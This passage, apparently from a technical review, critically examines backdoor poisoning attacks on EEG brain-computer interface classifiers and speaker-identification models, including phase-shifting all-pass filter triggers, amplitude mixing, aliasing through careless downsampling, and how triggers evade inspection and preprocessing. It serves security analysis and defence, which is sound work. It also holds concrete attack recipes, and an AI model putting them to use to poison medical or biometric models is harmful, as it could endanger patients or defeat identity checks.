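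Much of this lead may come from the search and not from using real amplitudes. The comparison attacks changed the first half of the electrodes in the list, whereas Professor X used a search to select the best half. With a random choice instead of the search, its results on EEGNet were 77%, 86% and 72%, against 78%, 83% and 81% for PulseMT. Mixing amplitudes without a search was about as effective as adding pulses.

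Liu and colleagues also calculate the success rate in an unusual way. They try every target class on every test segment, including the segment's own class, so a model that ignores the trigger scores one divided by the number of classes. Even if every segment already in the target class stayed there, the 86% for EEGNet on emotion would mean at least 79% success on the others, and the 94% for epilepsy would mean at least 93%.

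A larger problem is that the models barely perform their normal task on motor imagery, so poisoning had little accuracy to reduce. EEGNet's clean accuracy was 0.327 without poisoning and 0.323 with it, and the LSTM's was 0.264 in both cases, where chance is 0.25. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.48 for EEGNet on the same dataset, using two-second windows and testing on people not seen in training.

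Weak models may also make a clean-label attack easier, because a model is more likely to learn the trigger when the real features are hard to learn. The 99% attack success on motor imagery is therefore poor evidence of how the attack would affect a brain-computer interface that works well. On emotion and epilepsy, clean accuracy was roughly 0.5, which is further above chance, and attack success was lower.

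Liu and colleagues do not report how a clean model responds to the altered segments. This matters because the borrowed amplitudes come from a real example of the target class and could move even a clean model towards that class. This is unlikely to explain the motor-imagery result, since the models hardly recognise genuine examples.

The amount of poisoning is uncertain as well. The main results give a poisoning rate of 40%, but the comparison of search methods gives exactly the same figures for Professor X under a rate of 10%. A third set of results, which varies the rate, points to 40% as the correct label:

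| Stated poisoning rate | Emotion | Motor imagery | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 100% | 67% |
| 10% | 72% | 100% | 73% |
| 20% | 77% | 100% | 80% |
| 40% | 85% | 100% | 94% |

But a poisoning rate of 40% of the training set is hard to reconcile with the experiment. In the emotion dataset, one person supplies the poisoned segments and 13 people supply the rest, so the poisoned segments could amount to only about 8% of the clean ones unless some were repeated. The 40% might be a share of that one person's data, which would be about 3% of the training set. That would make the attack considerably more practical, but the description defines the rate relative to the whole training set.

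The motor-imagery results contain another inconsistency. With half the electrodes and a tenth of the frequencies, the success rate is 100% in one table and 37% in another. The second table repeats 37% for every share of electrodes from 10% to 100%, which suggests a copying error.

### Changing the phase with an all-pass filter

An attacker can also change only the phases and leave every amplitude as it is. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this to speech so that a speaker-identification model names the wrong person. It uses an all-pass filter, which lets all frequencies through at full strength but delays some more than others.

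The filter has a centre frequency $f_c$ and a number *r* between 0 and 1 that controls how narrowly the delay concentrates around it. If *x* is the original speech and *y* the output, each new output sample $y_m$ follows from

$$y_m-b\,y_{m-1}+r^2\,y_{m-2}=r^2\,x_m-b\,x_{m-1}+x_{m-2},\qquad b=2r\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f_c}{f_s}\right),$$

where $f_s$ is the sampling rate. The two sides have the same three weights in opposite order. At any frequency, both weighted sums therefore scale the amplitude by the same factor, so the output is as strong as the input and only the phase changes.

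Xiong and colleagues use *r* = 0.9 and a centre of 4,000 Hz on speech sampled at 16,000 Hz. This makes *b* zero, and the filter reduces to

$$y_m=0.81\,x_m+x_{m-2}-0.81\,y_{m-2}.$$

The attacker runs the speech through this filter ten times. Each output depends only on the current sample and a few earlier values, so the filter can work while someone is speaking, whereas Professor X needs the whole window.

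The trigger makes the part of the voice near 4,000 Hz lag slightly behind the rest, whereas an ordinary delay shifts all frequencies by the same time. This lag is easiest to describe as a group delay, which is how much later a narrow band of frequencies comes out of the filter, calculated as the negative slope of the phase with respect to frequency. After ten passes through the filter, the group delay is 11.9 milliseconds (191 samples) at 4,000 Hz, 0.8 milliseconds at 3,000 Hz, and 0.15 milliseconds at 1,000 Hz.

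If the original speech has phase $\phi_x$ at some frequency and the filters shift it by a total of $\phi_A$, the output has phase $\phi_x+\phi_A$. The shift is the same for every recording, but the output phase still varies between recordings because $\phi_x$ does.

### Fixed phase patterns

Two earlier attacks, PhaseBack and StealthPhase, overwrite phases instead of shifting them. They use the short-time Fourier transform, which applies the DFT to many short sections of a recording. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, PhaseBack set the phase in five low-frequency bins, from about 31 to 156 Hz, to the same value in all poisoned recordings. StealthPhase replaced the phases of the highest 150 bins, from about 3.3 to 8 kHz, with a pattern taken from reference speech.

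Both attacks make the poisoned recordings share actual phase values. In StealthPhase, neighbouring sections also overlap, so their imposed phases can conflict, and reassembling the recording may change some amplitudes too. An ideal all-pass filter avoids this because it acts on the recording as a whole.

Xiong and colleagues compared the attacks on two sets of recordings, each with 251 speakers. LibriSpeech contains people reading aloud, and VoxCeleb1 contains interviews and other media recordings. ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector take spectral features of the speech as input, while RawNet3 takes the waveform directly. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training recordings and relabeled them as the target speaker.

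| Dataset and model | PhaseBack | StealthPhase | GDBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, ECAPA-TDNN | 99% | 74% | 100% |
| LibriSpeech, x-vector | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| LibriSpeech, RawNet3 | 91% | 77% | 95% |
| VoxCeleb1, ECAPA-TDNN | 95% | 59% | 95% |
| VoxCeleb1, x-vector | 96% | 62% | 98% |
| VoxCeleb1, RawNet3 | 65% | 96% | 96% |
| Mean | 91% | 76% | 97% |

GDBack used the same filter in all six settings and changed clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Its success rates exclude recordings of the target speaker. Clean accuracy was about 99% on LibriSpeech and 74% to 81% on VoxCeleb1, so these models, unlike the motor-imagery models, had useful accuracy to preserve.

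The advantage over PhaseBack depends heavily on the result for RawNet3 on VoxCeleb1, without which PhaseBack's average would be 96%. The comparison also uses only one configuration of each earlier attack, and those attacks might do better with other bins. StealthPhase was worse than GDBack in all six settings, usually by a wide margin.

Some attacks that alter speech more obviously succeeded even more often. PBSM, which raises the pitch and inserts a short sound, averaged almost 100% success, and Speed Master, which changes the speed, averaged 98%. However, both reduce sound quality more than GDBack does. On one automatic quality scale, clean speech scored 4.1, GDBack 4.0, Speed Master 3.5 and PBSM 1.3.

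### Does the model really respond to phase?

Xiong and colleagues tested the phase and magnitude of triggered speech separately to find out which activates the backdoor. They used a fixed ECAPA-TDNN model and 1,000 recordings of people other than the target speaker. With the altered phase alone, the model classified 99.8% of the recordings as the target. With the magnitude alone, it classified 0.3% as the target, compared with 0.2% for clean speech. Reversing the filter's phase shift reduced the rate to 0.1%. These tests are strong evidence that the phase change activates the backdoor.

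ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector can detect this trigger even though their spectral features mostly describe magnitude, probably because a spectrogram measures magnitude in short sections, often 10 milliseconds apart. A delay of 12 milliseconds moves some of the energy near 4,000 Hz into a later section. This slightly changes the amplitudes in each section, while the amplitudes of the whole recording stay the same. The trigger is therefore phase-only in the full spectrum, but not necessarily in the features that the model receives.

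Xiong and colleagues also changed the filter at test time without retraining the model. The table lists their success rates alongside the delay at 4,000 Hz, which is calculated from the filter formula.

| Filter used at test time | Delay at 4,000 Hz | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes | 2.4 ms | 0.6% |
| Centre at 3,500 Hz | 2.7 ms | 0.9% |
| *r* = 0.7 | 3.7 ms | 1.9% |
| 4 passes | 4.8 ms | 17% |
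| *r* = 0.8 | 5.7 ms | 39% |
| 6 passes | 7.1 ms | 68% |
| *r* = 0.85 | 7.8 ms | 85% |
| 8 passes | 9.5 ms | 94% |
| Original filter | 11.9 ms | 99% |

Attack success rises steadily with the delay at 4,000 Hz, whichever setting changes. The filter centred at 3,500 Hz still delays its own centre frequency by about 12 milliseconds, but it almost never activates the backdoor. The model has therefore learned to respond to a delay in a particular band. Somewhat stronger filters also work. With 14 passes, the attack succeeds 99.9% of the time, although the attacker used only 10 in training.

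The attacker can choose a different band if the poisoned and test recordings use the same filter. When Xiong and colleagues retrained the model for other centre frequencies, the attack's success rate remained high over a broad range. They left a clean-label version to future work. GDBack's poisoning is therefore easier to notice than its trigger, because poisoned recordings of one speaker are still labelled as another.

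### Mixing channels without mixing frequencies

The adversarial filtering attack by Meng and colleagues also adds no outside signal. Its "filter" is a square matrix *W* that combines the EEG channels at each moment. Because the matrix uses no earlier or later samples, it cannot delay or suppress particular frequencies as an ordinary filter can.

The DFT of each channel is a sum over time, so combining the channels before or after the transform gives the same result. If $\mathbf X_k$ lists the coefficients of all the channels at bin *k*, the altered coefficients are

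$$\mathbf X'_k=W\mathbf X_k .$$

Bin 24 of the output depends only on bin 24 of the inputs, so the attack moves nothing from one frequency to another. It can still change the spectrum of an individual channel. Suppose the first channel has no 12 Hz activity and the second has a 12 Hz oscillation of amplitude 1. Adding a fifth of the second channel to the first gives the first a 12 Hz oscillation of amplitude 0.2, although the recording as a whole already contained that frequency.

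Meng and colleagues build the backdoor's matrix without fitting it to a model. They add random numbers to the matrix that leaves all channels unchanged, with half of the channels set to zero to limit the distortion. With 5% poisoning and changed labels, three convolutional networks put 90% to 98% of triggered trials from new people into the target class, compared with 3% to 21% for clean models. The attack was less reliable when they trained a separate model for each person, with success rates of 41% to 97%. They attribute this to the smaller training sets.

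These results are much better than those of AdverMT, which Liu and colleagues adapted from a single-target attack to handle several target classes. AdverMT stayed close to chance on motor imagery and epilepsy. Its failure is little evidence of how well the original attack works, because the original needs to teach the model only one matrix and one target.

### Other kinds of sensor data

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from EEG and speech. Huang and colleagues tested FreqBack on wearable sensors and gas readings, but it can add energy at any frequency and has no rule that keeps the trigger's spectrum natural. Neither amplitude mixing nor all-pass filtering appears to have been tested as a backdoor trigger on machine vibration, electrocardiograms (ECG), radar or radio signals.

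Amplitude mixing should be easy to apply to other sensors because it needs only a real recording and a DFT, but whether the result would look natural depends on the signal. A rotating machine, for example, produces strong spectral lines at multiples of its speed. If the trigger recording came from a machine running at a different speed, mixing in its amplitudes would add lines at foreign frequencies.

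GDBack's settings would need to change for slower sensors. Its filter delays the centre frequency by 191 samples, a tiny part of the 48,000 in a three-second speech recording. At 100 samples per second, the same filter would centre on 25 Hz and delay it by 1.9 seconds, almost the whole of a two-second window. Applying the filter only once would reduce the delay to 19 samples, or 0.19 seconds. A model might learn this weaker trigger, but the speech experiments cannot show whether it would.

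## Do spectral triggers escape inspection of the waveform?

Papers on backdoor attacks often describe their triggers as stealthy or imperceptible. To test this, a person could inspect a plot of the signal, a program could check for readings that are unusually large or change unusually fast, and a specialist could check whether each recording fits its label. The label check can expose poisoned data even when the trigger is invisible.

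The evidence from three attacks on sensor data is thin:

| Attack | Person looking at a plot | Numerical check | Label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA | Example plots, no reviewers | Trigger size on 13 datasets | None; poisoned samples have wrong labels |
| FreqBack | Example plots, no reviewers | Size penalty in the objective, but no waveform size reported | None; poisoned samples have wrong labels |
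| Professor X | Example plots, no reviewers | None | None; labels stay correct by design |

TSBA's generator works on the waveform, not the spectrum. It still belongs in the comparison because Jiang and colleagues claim that its triggers are inconspicuous in both, and because they measured trigger size more thoroughly than the others did.

### How a small average can hide a large change

Their measure is the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the trigger. If the trigger changes reading *m* by $\delta_m$, its RMS size relative to the signal's range is

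$$\rho=\frac{1}{\max x-\min x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\delta_m^2}.$$

Squaring stops positive and negative changes from cancelling out. But the formula ignores how the changes are arranged, so very different triggers can get the same score. Suppose a series has 200 readings and spans five units. All of these triggers have an RMS size of 2.1%:

| Trigger | Readings changed | Largest change | Share of the signal's range |
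|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cosine | 200 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Short burst | 9 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Single spike | 1 | 1.5 | 30% |

The spike would be obvious in most plots, while the cosine could pass for noise if the signal is already jagged.

Dividing a trigger's size by the signal's range can also understate how visible the trigger is. In a heartbeat trace with peaks of 1 millivolt, for example, the nearly flat line between beats might fluctuate by about 0.02 millivolts. A steady trigger with an RMS size of 2.1% of the range would be about as large as those fluctuations, so it would visibly roughen the flat parts despite being tiny beside the peaks.

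A defender cannot calculate this RMS size, because that requires the clean version of the series. The attacker can use it to measure how much the trigger distorts the signal, but not to determine whether a program given only the triggered series would flag it.

### TSBA's 2.1%

Jiang and colleagues report that TSBA's triggers had an average RMS size of 2.1% over 13 datasets, well below the 10% limit on any single change. Seven of the eight single-channel datasets had averages between 0.8% and 2.1%, so the other six datasets, five of which have several channels, must average about 2.9%.

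They also give the RMS size for the 1% of points with the largest absolute values. On the earthquake data, the trigger's size was 0.8% overall but 6.1% at those points. If these figures describe a typical series, about five of its 512 readings contain more than half of the trigger's energy:

$$0.01\times\left(\frac{6.1}{0.8}\right)^2\approx 0.58.$$

A steady tone could not be this uneven, because its largest change is only 1.4 times its RMS size. The ratio was between 2.3 and 4.2 on the other six datasets with both figures available, so the earthquake triggers were unusually concentrated.

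The claim that TSBA is inconspicuous in both waveform and spectrum rests on two example series, one from an ECG dataset and one from the earthquake data. Jiang and colleagues also say that a generative adversarial network makes the triggered series realistic. Such a network normally includes a second model trained to tell generated data from real data, which pushes the generator towards realism, but their published training procedure has no second model. It trains the generator only to produce the target class, and the 10% limit is the only explicit constraint on how visible the triggers are.

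They contrast TSBA's smooth triggers with their mains-interference baseline, which left a "suspicious sawtooth effect" across the whole signal. But that interference averaged 10% in size, almost five times as much as TSBA's triggers, so the plots don't show how much of TSBA's advantage comes from its smoother shape and how much from its smaller size.

### Smooth signals expose fast ripples

Whether a ripple is visible depends on how much the signal normally changes from one reading to the next. For an oscillation at frequency *f*, sampled $f_s$ times per second, the RMS difference between neighbouring readings is its RMS size multiplied by $2\sin(\pi f/f_s)$, so a faster oscillation of the same RMS size changes more between readings.

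The table compares the earlier 12 Hz ripple, which has an amplitude of 0.05 and is sampled at 100 Hz, with two signals of unit variance: white noise and a slow wave that completes one cycle in two seconds.

| Signal | RMS size | RMS step between readings |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Hz ripple | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| White noise | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 Hz wave | 1 | 0.031 |

The ripple is the same size relative to both signals. In the noise, it raises the typical step by less than 0.02%, too little to see in a plot. On the slow wave, it raises the typical step by 30% and makes the clean curve visibly wavy. A 40 Hz ripple of the same amplitude would have steps of 0.067, more than twice those of the slow wave.

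Given how smooth such signals normally are, a program could run this check without a clean copy of the series. The check would suit temperature or pressure readings better than EEG. None of the three papers reports testing its triggers this way.

### Why short series leave less room

Image attacks can make each change very small by spreading a trigger over many values. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, while the shortest one-channel series in TSBA's tests has only 96.

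If the noise in each value is independent and the model combines the evidence as well as possible, the evidence for a trigger grows with the square root of the number of values. To be as recognisable as in the image, a trigger in the 96-step series would have to change each value about √32, or 5.7, times as much. This is only a rough guide, because real models combine evidence imperfectly and the noise in neighbouring readings is often correlated.

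It also means that not all sensor recordings are small. The one-second emotion recordings that Liu and colleagues used contain 200 readings from each of 62 electrodes, or 12,400 values. That is four times as many as the small image, although neighbouring electrodes record similar signals. The argument that time series offer little room to hide a trigger applies best to short recordings from a single sensor.

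### FreqBack's example plots

Huang and colleagues plot triggered EEG from their eye-state dataset for two models, an LSTM and a TCN. They conclude that FreqBack changes fewer positions and uses a smaller budget than other attacks. They do not report how many readings changed or the RMS size of the triggers.

The size penalty in FreqBack's objective squares each change, so it penalizes one large change more than several small ones with the same total. This favors spreading the trigger out, so the penalty doesn't explain why FreqBack would change fewer positions.

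Huang and colleagues plot five sets of trigger spectra, including those for the epilepsy and eye-state data. The table gives the highest labelled value on each plot's axis, which roughly indicates the height of the largest peak.

| Dataset and model | FreqBack | PGD | TSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, CNN | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Greenhouse gases, CNN | 15 | 4 | 20 |
| Stock prices, TCN | 4 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
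| Epilepsy, BiRNN | 0.0015 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Eye state, LSTM | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

FreqBack's peak is higher than PGD's in three cases, about equal in one and far lower in one. The last row casts some doubt on the claim of a smaller budget, because it covers the same dataset and one of the same models as the waveform plots. A high peak doesn't prove that the whole trigger is large, since the other frequencies also contribute to its size, but it is a reason to want the missing RMS figures.

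The visible size of that peak depends on how the DFT is scaled. Under NumPy's default convention, a coefficient of 1.5 in a 200-step series corresponds to a ripple of amplitude 0.015. If the forward and inverse transforms each divide by √*N* instead, the amplitude is 0.21, which is over two-thirds of PGD's limit of 0.3. The epilepsy trigger would have an amplitude below 0.001 under either convention, making it invisible in an ordinary plot.

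### Does high-frequency EEG pass for noise?

Professor X's search favours high frequencies because Liu and colleagues associate them with environmental noise in EEG. The reward for this is modest. In a one-second segment, with frequency bins 1 Hz apart, raising the lowest chosen frequency from 10 to 50 Hz adds as much reward as raising attack success by ten percentage points.

Liu and colleagues' evidence is a set of plots with 11 columns, one for each class in the three datasets. Each column shows the clean EEG, the triggered EEG and the difference between them, with and without the high-frequency reward. They describe the clean and triggered EEG as almost the same with the reward, but call the poisoned EEG "conspicuous" without it. They give no measure of the difference, so it is hard to tell how much the reward helps or whether these examples are typical.

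A simpler explanation for the plots than resemblance to noise may be that EEG is generally weaker at high frequencies. Professor X mixes amplitudes from two recordings, so the size of the change depends on how strong those recordings are at the chosen frequency. In the earlier example, mixing amplitudes of 10 and 4 had the same effect as adding a ripple of 0.048. If both amplitudes were a tenth as large, the ripple would be 0.0048. The same mixing ratio therefore changes the waveform less at high frequencies. This difference should be especially large in the emotion recordings, because Liu and colleagues had filtered out most activity above 50 Hz.

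Mixed amplitudes change the waveform least at frequencies where the signal is weak. This reverses the usual advice for hiding a tone of fixed size, which is easiest to hide where the signal is already strong.

Specialists may not always dismiss fast activity as noise, either. Liu and colleagues cite a study of high-frequency activity at the start of seizures when arguing that the EEG spectrum is rich in information. Someone reviewing epilepsy recordings may therefore have reason to look closely at the frequencies the attack tends to use.

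### No blinded tests

None of the three papers reports a blinded test, in which clinicians or engineers judge recordings without knowing which ones contain a trigger. The claim that the triggers are "imperceptible" therefore rests on example plots and, for TSBA, on a measure of distance from the clean signal.

The plots for TSBA and Professor X show the clean and triggered signals side by side or overlaid. This makes small differences easier to find than in practice, where a reviewer sees only the triggered version. But the reviewer has advantages that a reader of a few published plots lacks. The reviewer would know what such recordings normally look like and could notice an unusual one without the original, and reviewing many poisoned samples together might reveal a feature they share.

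A blinded test would show reviewers pairs of recordings, one clean and one triggered, and ask them to pick the triggered one. Guessing would be right half the time. The test would need many pairs, because even a score of 50 out of 100 would be compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 60%. Testing reviewers on whole datasets would be more realistic, since someone checking training data doesn't know in advance that half the recordings are triggered.

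The claim has spread without the missing test. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes a clean-label EEG poisoning method that matches Professor X. It calls the poisoned waveforms "visually indistinguishable" from clean ones and says the method defeats label checks and spectral inspection. The mention of spectral inspection may come from the misleading name of a defence that Liu and colleagues tested, Spectral Signature, which looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal representations, not in the EEG's frequencies.

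### Labels that fit the signal

Clean labels protect an attacker against specialists who know what each class should look like. Liu and colleagues give the example of epilepsy, where seizure EEG contains more spikes and sharp waves than normal EEG. If an attacker labelled a seizure recording "normal", a neurologist could notice the wrong label without seeing the trigger. Professor X avoids this because its poisoned recordings keep their correct labels. They also keep their original phases, which help determine where oscillations line up to form a spike.

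The protection matters less for classes that are hard to recognise. In the epilepsy dataset, Liu and colleagues defined the periods before and after a seizure by time, making each as long as the seizure. They took normal recordings from at least half an hour away from any seizure. A specialist might struggle to tell a one-second segment recorded shortly before a seizure from a normal one, so even a wrong label could go unnoticed. The same is probably true of the emotion data, where the label depends on which video the person was watching.

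Label checks also matter only if someone other than the attacker sees the training data. FreqBack's attacker trains the model and delivers it to the victim, who never sees the wrong labels. TSBA's wrong labels are more likely to expose the attack when its attacker contributes poisoned samples to someone else's training set. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the victim may inspect the data by eye in that case, but they did not test whether a specialist would spot the wrong labels.

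Correct labels hide the poisoning, but when the attacker later uses the trigger, the model's output no longer fits the signal. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a monitor report a normal state while the patient is having a seizure. If the trigger is as faint as they claim, the seizure's spikes would still be visible in the EEG, and a clinician watching it could see that the monitor was wrong.

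## Do spectral triggers survive filtering and resampling?

Engineers usually filter noise out of sensor readings, resample them to a common rate and cut them into windows before passing them to a model. A trigger that nobody notices in the waveform is still useless if one of these steps removes it.

### How a filter changes a trigger

A linear filter multiplies each frequency by a fixed number, its gain. If $H_k$ is the gain at bin *k*, $X_k$ the signal's coefficient and $P_k$ the trigger's, the filter's output is

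$$H_k\,(X_k+P_k)=H_kX_k+H_kP_k,$$

apart from small effects at the edges of the window. The magnitude of the gain scales the amplitude, and its angle shifts the phase. A linear filter cannot move energy to another frequency, so a trigger survives only at frequencies that the filter passes.

A filter that only weakens the trigger may not stop an attack. The 12 Hz ripple in the earlier example shifted one coefficient by 5, and a gain of 0.1 would reduce that shift to 0.5. But the filter would also shrink the signal's own 12 Hz activity tenfold, so the ratio between the two would stay the same. A model trained on the filtered data could still learn the trigger, although the whole band would be faint compared with the rest of the signal.

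Filtering can make a trigger larger if the signal is standardised afterwards, as Meng and colleagues did with their EEG data. Standardising includes dividing the signal by its standard deviation. If a filter removes three-quarters of the signal's variance, the standard deviation halves, so everything left, including a trigger in the passband, becomes twice as large as it would be without the filter.

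Meng and colleagues conclude that preprocessing cannot remove their pulse trigger, and illustrate this with plots of example EEG trials before and after preprocessing. A better reason to expect the trigger to survive is that the pulse train has spectral lines at multiples of 5 Hz. The 8 to 30 Hz filter therefore keeps the lines from 10 to 30 Hz, which carry about three-fifths of the train's power, and the 1 to 40 Hz filter keeps almost nine-tenths. A different filter could still remove the trigger, since one that passed only 6 to 9 Hz would block every line.

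### Filtering before training or only afterwards

If the victim applies the same filter to the training data and later inputs, the filter removes any trigger outside the passband before training, so no backdoor forms, although any wrong labels remain in the training data. A trigger inside the passband is filtered the same way in training and in use, so the filter creates no mismatch between the two.

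If a filter is added after training, even a partial change to the trigger could stop the model from recognising it, because the model learned the unfiltered version. Some models tolerate a weaker trigger, however. On the flashed-image dataset, Meng and colleagues got similar success rates from test pulses with amplitudes between 0.4% and 1.0% of the EEG's standard deviation. Filtering after training can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because the model hasn't learned to handle the changes it makes to them.

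Whether a trigger survives also depends on where the attacker adds it. An attacker who edits a dataset after filtering can use a frequency that the filter would have blocked. At test time, that trigger works only if the attacker can again add it after the filter. The filter would block the same frequency if it arrived as interference picked up by the electrodes.

In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang and colleagues filtered two motor-imagery datasets to 8–30 Hz and used a 1 Hz sine wave as one of their triggers. When they poisoned 5% of trials, chosen at random, this trigger succeeded 53% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and network. A common design, the fourth-order Butterworth filter, would reduce a 1 Hz tone to about 1/4,000 of its amplitude if its lower cutoff were 8 Hz. They do not state the order of the steps, but the success rates suggest that they added the sine wave after filtering.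 If so, the result applies to an attacker who can edit processed data, but not to one who can only disturb the recording.

The same work shows that a mismatch between training and use can weaken an attack without removing any frequency. In one experiment, the victim adapted recordings of one set of imagined movements to a partly different set by combining the EEG channels using a separate matrix for each person and class. The trigger kept its frequencies, but its strength on each channel changed in the training data. Even with 20% poisoning, the attack succeeded only 7% to 25% of the time when the trials to poison were selected at random. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the matrices distorted the trigger.

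### Resampling can move a trigger

Suppose an attacker adds a 60 Hz trigger to data recorded at 200 Hz, and the victim downsamples the data to 100 Hz, which lowers the Nyquist frequency to 50 Hz. A proper resampling routine first applies an anti-aliasing filter, which removes everything above 50 Hz, including the trigger.

If the victim simply keeps every second reading, the trigger survives at a different frequency. Reading number *j* in the shortened series was number 2*j* in the original, so the trigger becomes

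$$\cos\!\left(2\pi\cdot\frac{60\cdot 2j}{200}\right)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.6\,j)=\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.4\,j).$$

The last two expressions are equal because their angles add up to a whole number of turns for every *j*. At 100 readings per second, 0.4 cycles per reading is 40 Hz. The amplitude does not change.

| Trigger at 200 Hz sampling | At 100 Hz, with anti-aliasing | At 100 Hz, without |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Hz | 12 Hz | 12 Hz |
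| 60 Hz | Removed | 40 Hz |
| 88 Hz | Removed | 12 Hz |

An attacker who knew that the victim skipped the anti-aliasing filter could add interference at 88 Hz to produce a 12 Hz trigger. If the victim resampled both the training data and later inputs this way, the model would learn the false frequency and respond to it in use. If the victim started resampling only after training, a model that had learned a 60 Hz trigger would receive a 40 Hz one.

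The order of filtering and downsampling can matter. Liu and colleagues describe downsampling their emotion recordings from 1,000 to 200 Hz and then keeping 0.3 to 50 Hz. Without anti-aliasing, 160 Hz interference in the original recording would appear at 40 Hz after downsampling and pass through the filter. Filtering to 50 Hz first would have removed it. Many resampling routines include an anti-aliasing filter, so the order alone does not mean that aliasing occurred.

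### Mismatched sampling rates, windows and start times

The frequency in hertz of a trigger stored as a list of samples depends on the sampling rate. A trigger that completes 0.06 cycles per sample is a 12 Hz oscillation on a device sampling at 200 Hz and a 6 Hz oscillation on one sampling at 100 Hz. A model that takes the samples directly would receive the same trigger pattern from both devices, although the underlying signal would look different. If the victim converts all recordings to one rate first, the model receives two different triggers.

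A trigger created by physical interference has a fixed frequency in hertz, but its frequency in cycles per sample depends on the device's sampling rate. A 12 Hz disturbance completes 0.06 cycles per sample on a device that samples at 200 Hz and 0.12 on one that samples at 100 Hz. The model receives a consistent trigger from both devices only if the victim resamples the data to a common rate.

A moderate mismatch in sampling rate can disable a trigger. GDBack's filter is centred at 4,000 Hz for speech sampled at 16,000 Hz. Applying the same coefficients to speech sampled at 14,000 Hz would move the centre to 3,500 Hz, where the filter almost never activated the backdoor.

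Jiang and colleagues tested a related change by adding frequency-shifted copies of the EEG to the training data. Averaged over four datasets, the pulse trigger's success rate fell from 83% to 81% on EEGNet and from 68% to 54% on DeepCNN, but rose from 27% to 42% on a shallower network. They conclude that adding such copies generally did not protect the model significantly. The original poisoned trials remained in the training set, however, so the model could still learn the unshifted trigger. They did not test whether the attack still works when the trigger's frequency is wrong at the time of use.

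Window length affects how easily a model could recognise a steady tone. The tone's DFT coefficient grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the typical coefficient of white noise grows with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the window of the 12 Hz example from 200 to 800 samples raises the trigger's shift from 5 to 20, but the typical noise coefficient only from 14 to 28. A new window length can also put the tone between two bins. If it falls halfway between them, it gives each about 64% of the magnitude it would give a single bin if centred on it.

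Professor X depends more on the window because the attacker calculates a separate change for each one-second segment. If the victim's windows started half a second later, each would contain parts of two altered segments. The two changes may not line up, so the amplitudes in the new window would generally differ from those the model learned. Window choices vary in practice, and Jiang and colleagues used three-second windows from the same motor-imagery dataset that Liu and colleagues cut into one-second pieces.

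An unknown start time is easier to handle, at least for a repeating trigger. Both EEG pulse attacks delayed the pulses by a random amount of up to 80% of a period. The 83%, 68% and 27% success rates above, for one pulse per second and 5% poisoning, all come from training with these random delays. Models without a backdoor put at most 5% of the triggered trials, on average, into the target class. The two deeper networks therefore learned the pulses fairly well without a fixed start, while the shallow one often failed.

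GDBack needs no such randomisation because its filter applies the same delays no matter when the recording starts. The success rate was 99.8% when the triggered speech was shifted by 80 milliseconds, compared with 99.7% without the shift. Raising or lowering the volume by 20% also made almost no difference.

### Professor X after filtering

Professor X has the most direct filtering test on sensor data. Liu and colleagues preprocessed the poisoned EEG, trained EEGNet on it, and measured clean accuracy and attack success. The test therefore covers a victim who filters the data before training, but not one who adds a filter after training.

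The two filters are labeled "20 Hz low" and "30 Hz high". The second is described as a high-stop filter, which removes frequencies above 30 Hz. The first presumably removes frequencies below 20 Hz, which fits the results, since a trigger concentrated at high frequencies survived the first filter but failed after the second.

The comparison version, labelled "unscattered" below, omits the reward for spacing out the chosen frequencies but keeps the small reward for high ones. Each cell gives attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets.

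| Dataset and version | No filter | Below 20 Hz removed | Above 30 Hz removed | "25% down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, scattered | 0.857 (0.535) | 0.829 (0.512) | 0.892 (0.463) | 0.908 (0.518) |
| Emotion, unscattered | 0.859 (0.506) | 0.816 (0.492) | 0.333 (0.466) | 0.807 (0.498) |
| Motor imagery, scattered | 1.000 (0.323) | 1.000 (0.285) | 1.000 (0.329) | 1.000 (0.321) |
| Motor imagery, unscattered | 1.000 (0.298) | 1.000 (0.264) | 0.250 (0.322) | 0.990 (0.284) |
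| Epilepsy, scattered | 0.944 (0.497) | 0.914 (0.492) | 0.856 (0.494) | 0.818 (0.516) |
| Epilepsy, unscattered | 0.250 (0.515) | 0.864 (0.477) | 0.250 (0.508) | 0.249 (0.510) |

Scattering the trigger helped it survive filtering on two datasets. After a filter removed everything above 30 Hz, the scattered trigger had a success rate of 0.892 on the emotion dataset and 1.000 on the motor-imagery dataset. The unscattered trigger's rate fell to 0.333 and 0.250, which is chance for three and four classes. But the motor-imagery models were close to chance at their normal task, so the emotion result is stronger evidence.

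The epilepsy comparison shows little about filtering, because the unscattered trigger was already at chance without a filter. Oddly, its success rose to 0.864 when the low frequencies were removed. Perhaps the model learned the faint high-frequency trigger only once the stronger low frequencies were gone, but a failed training run or a copying error could also explain the pattern. Liu and colleagues also report an average of 0.920 for the scattered trigger on epilepsy, but the three preprocessed results average 0.863. The other five reported averages match their rows.

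The meaning of "25% down" is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues describe it only as down-sampling. It could mean reducing the sampling rate to 25% or by 25%:

| Dataset | Original rate | Nyquist if reduced to 25% | Nyquist if reduced by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 200 Hz | 25 Hz | 75 Hz |
| Motor imagery | 250 Hz | 31 Hz | 94 Hz |
| Epilepsy | 256 Hz | 32 Hz | 96 Hz |

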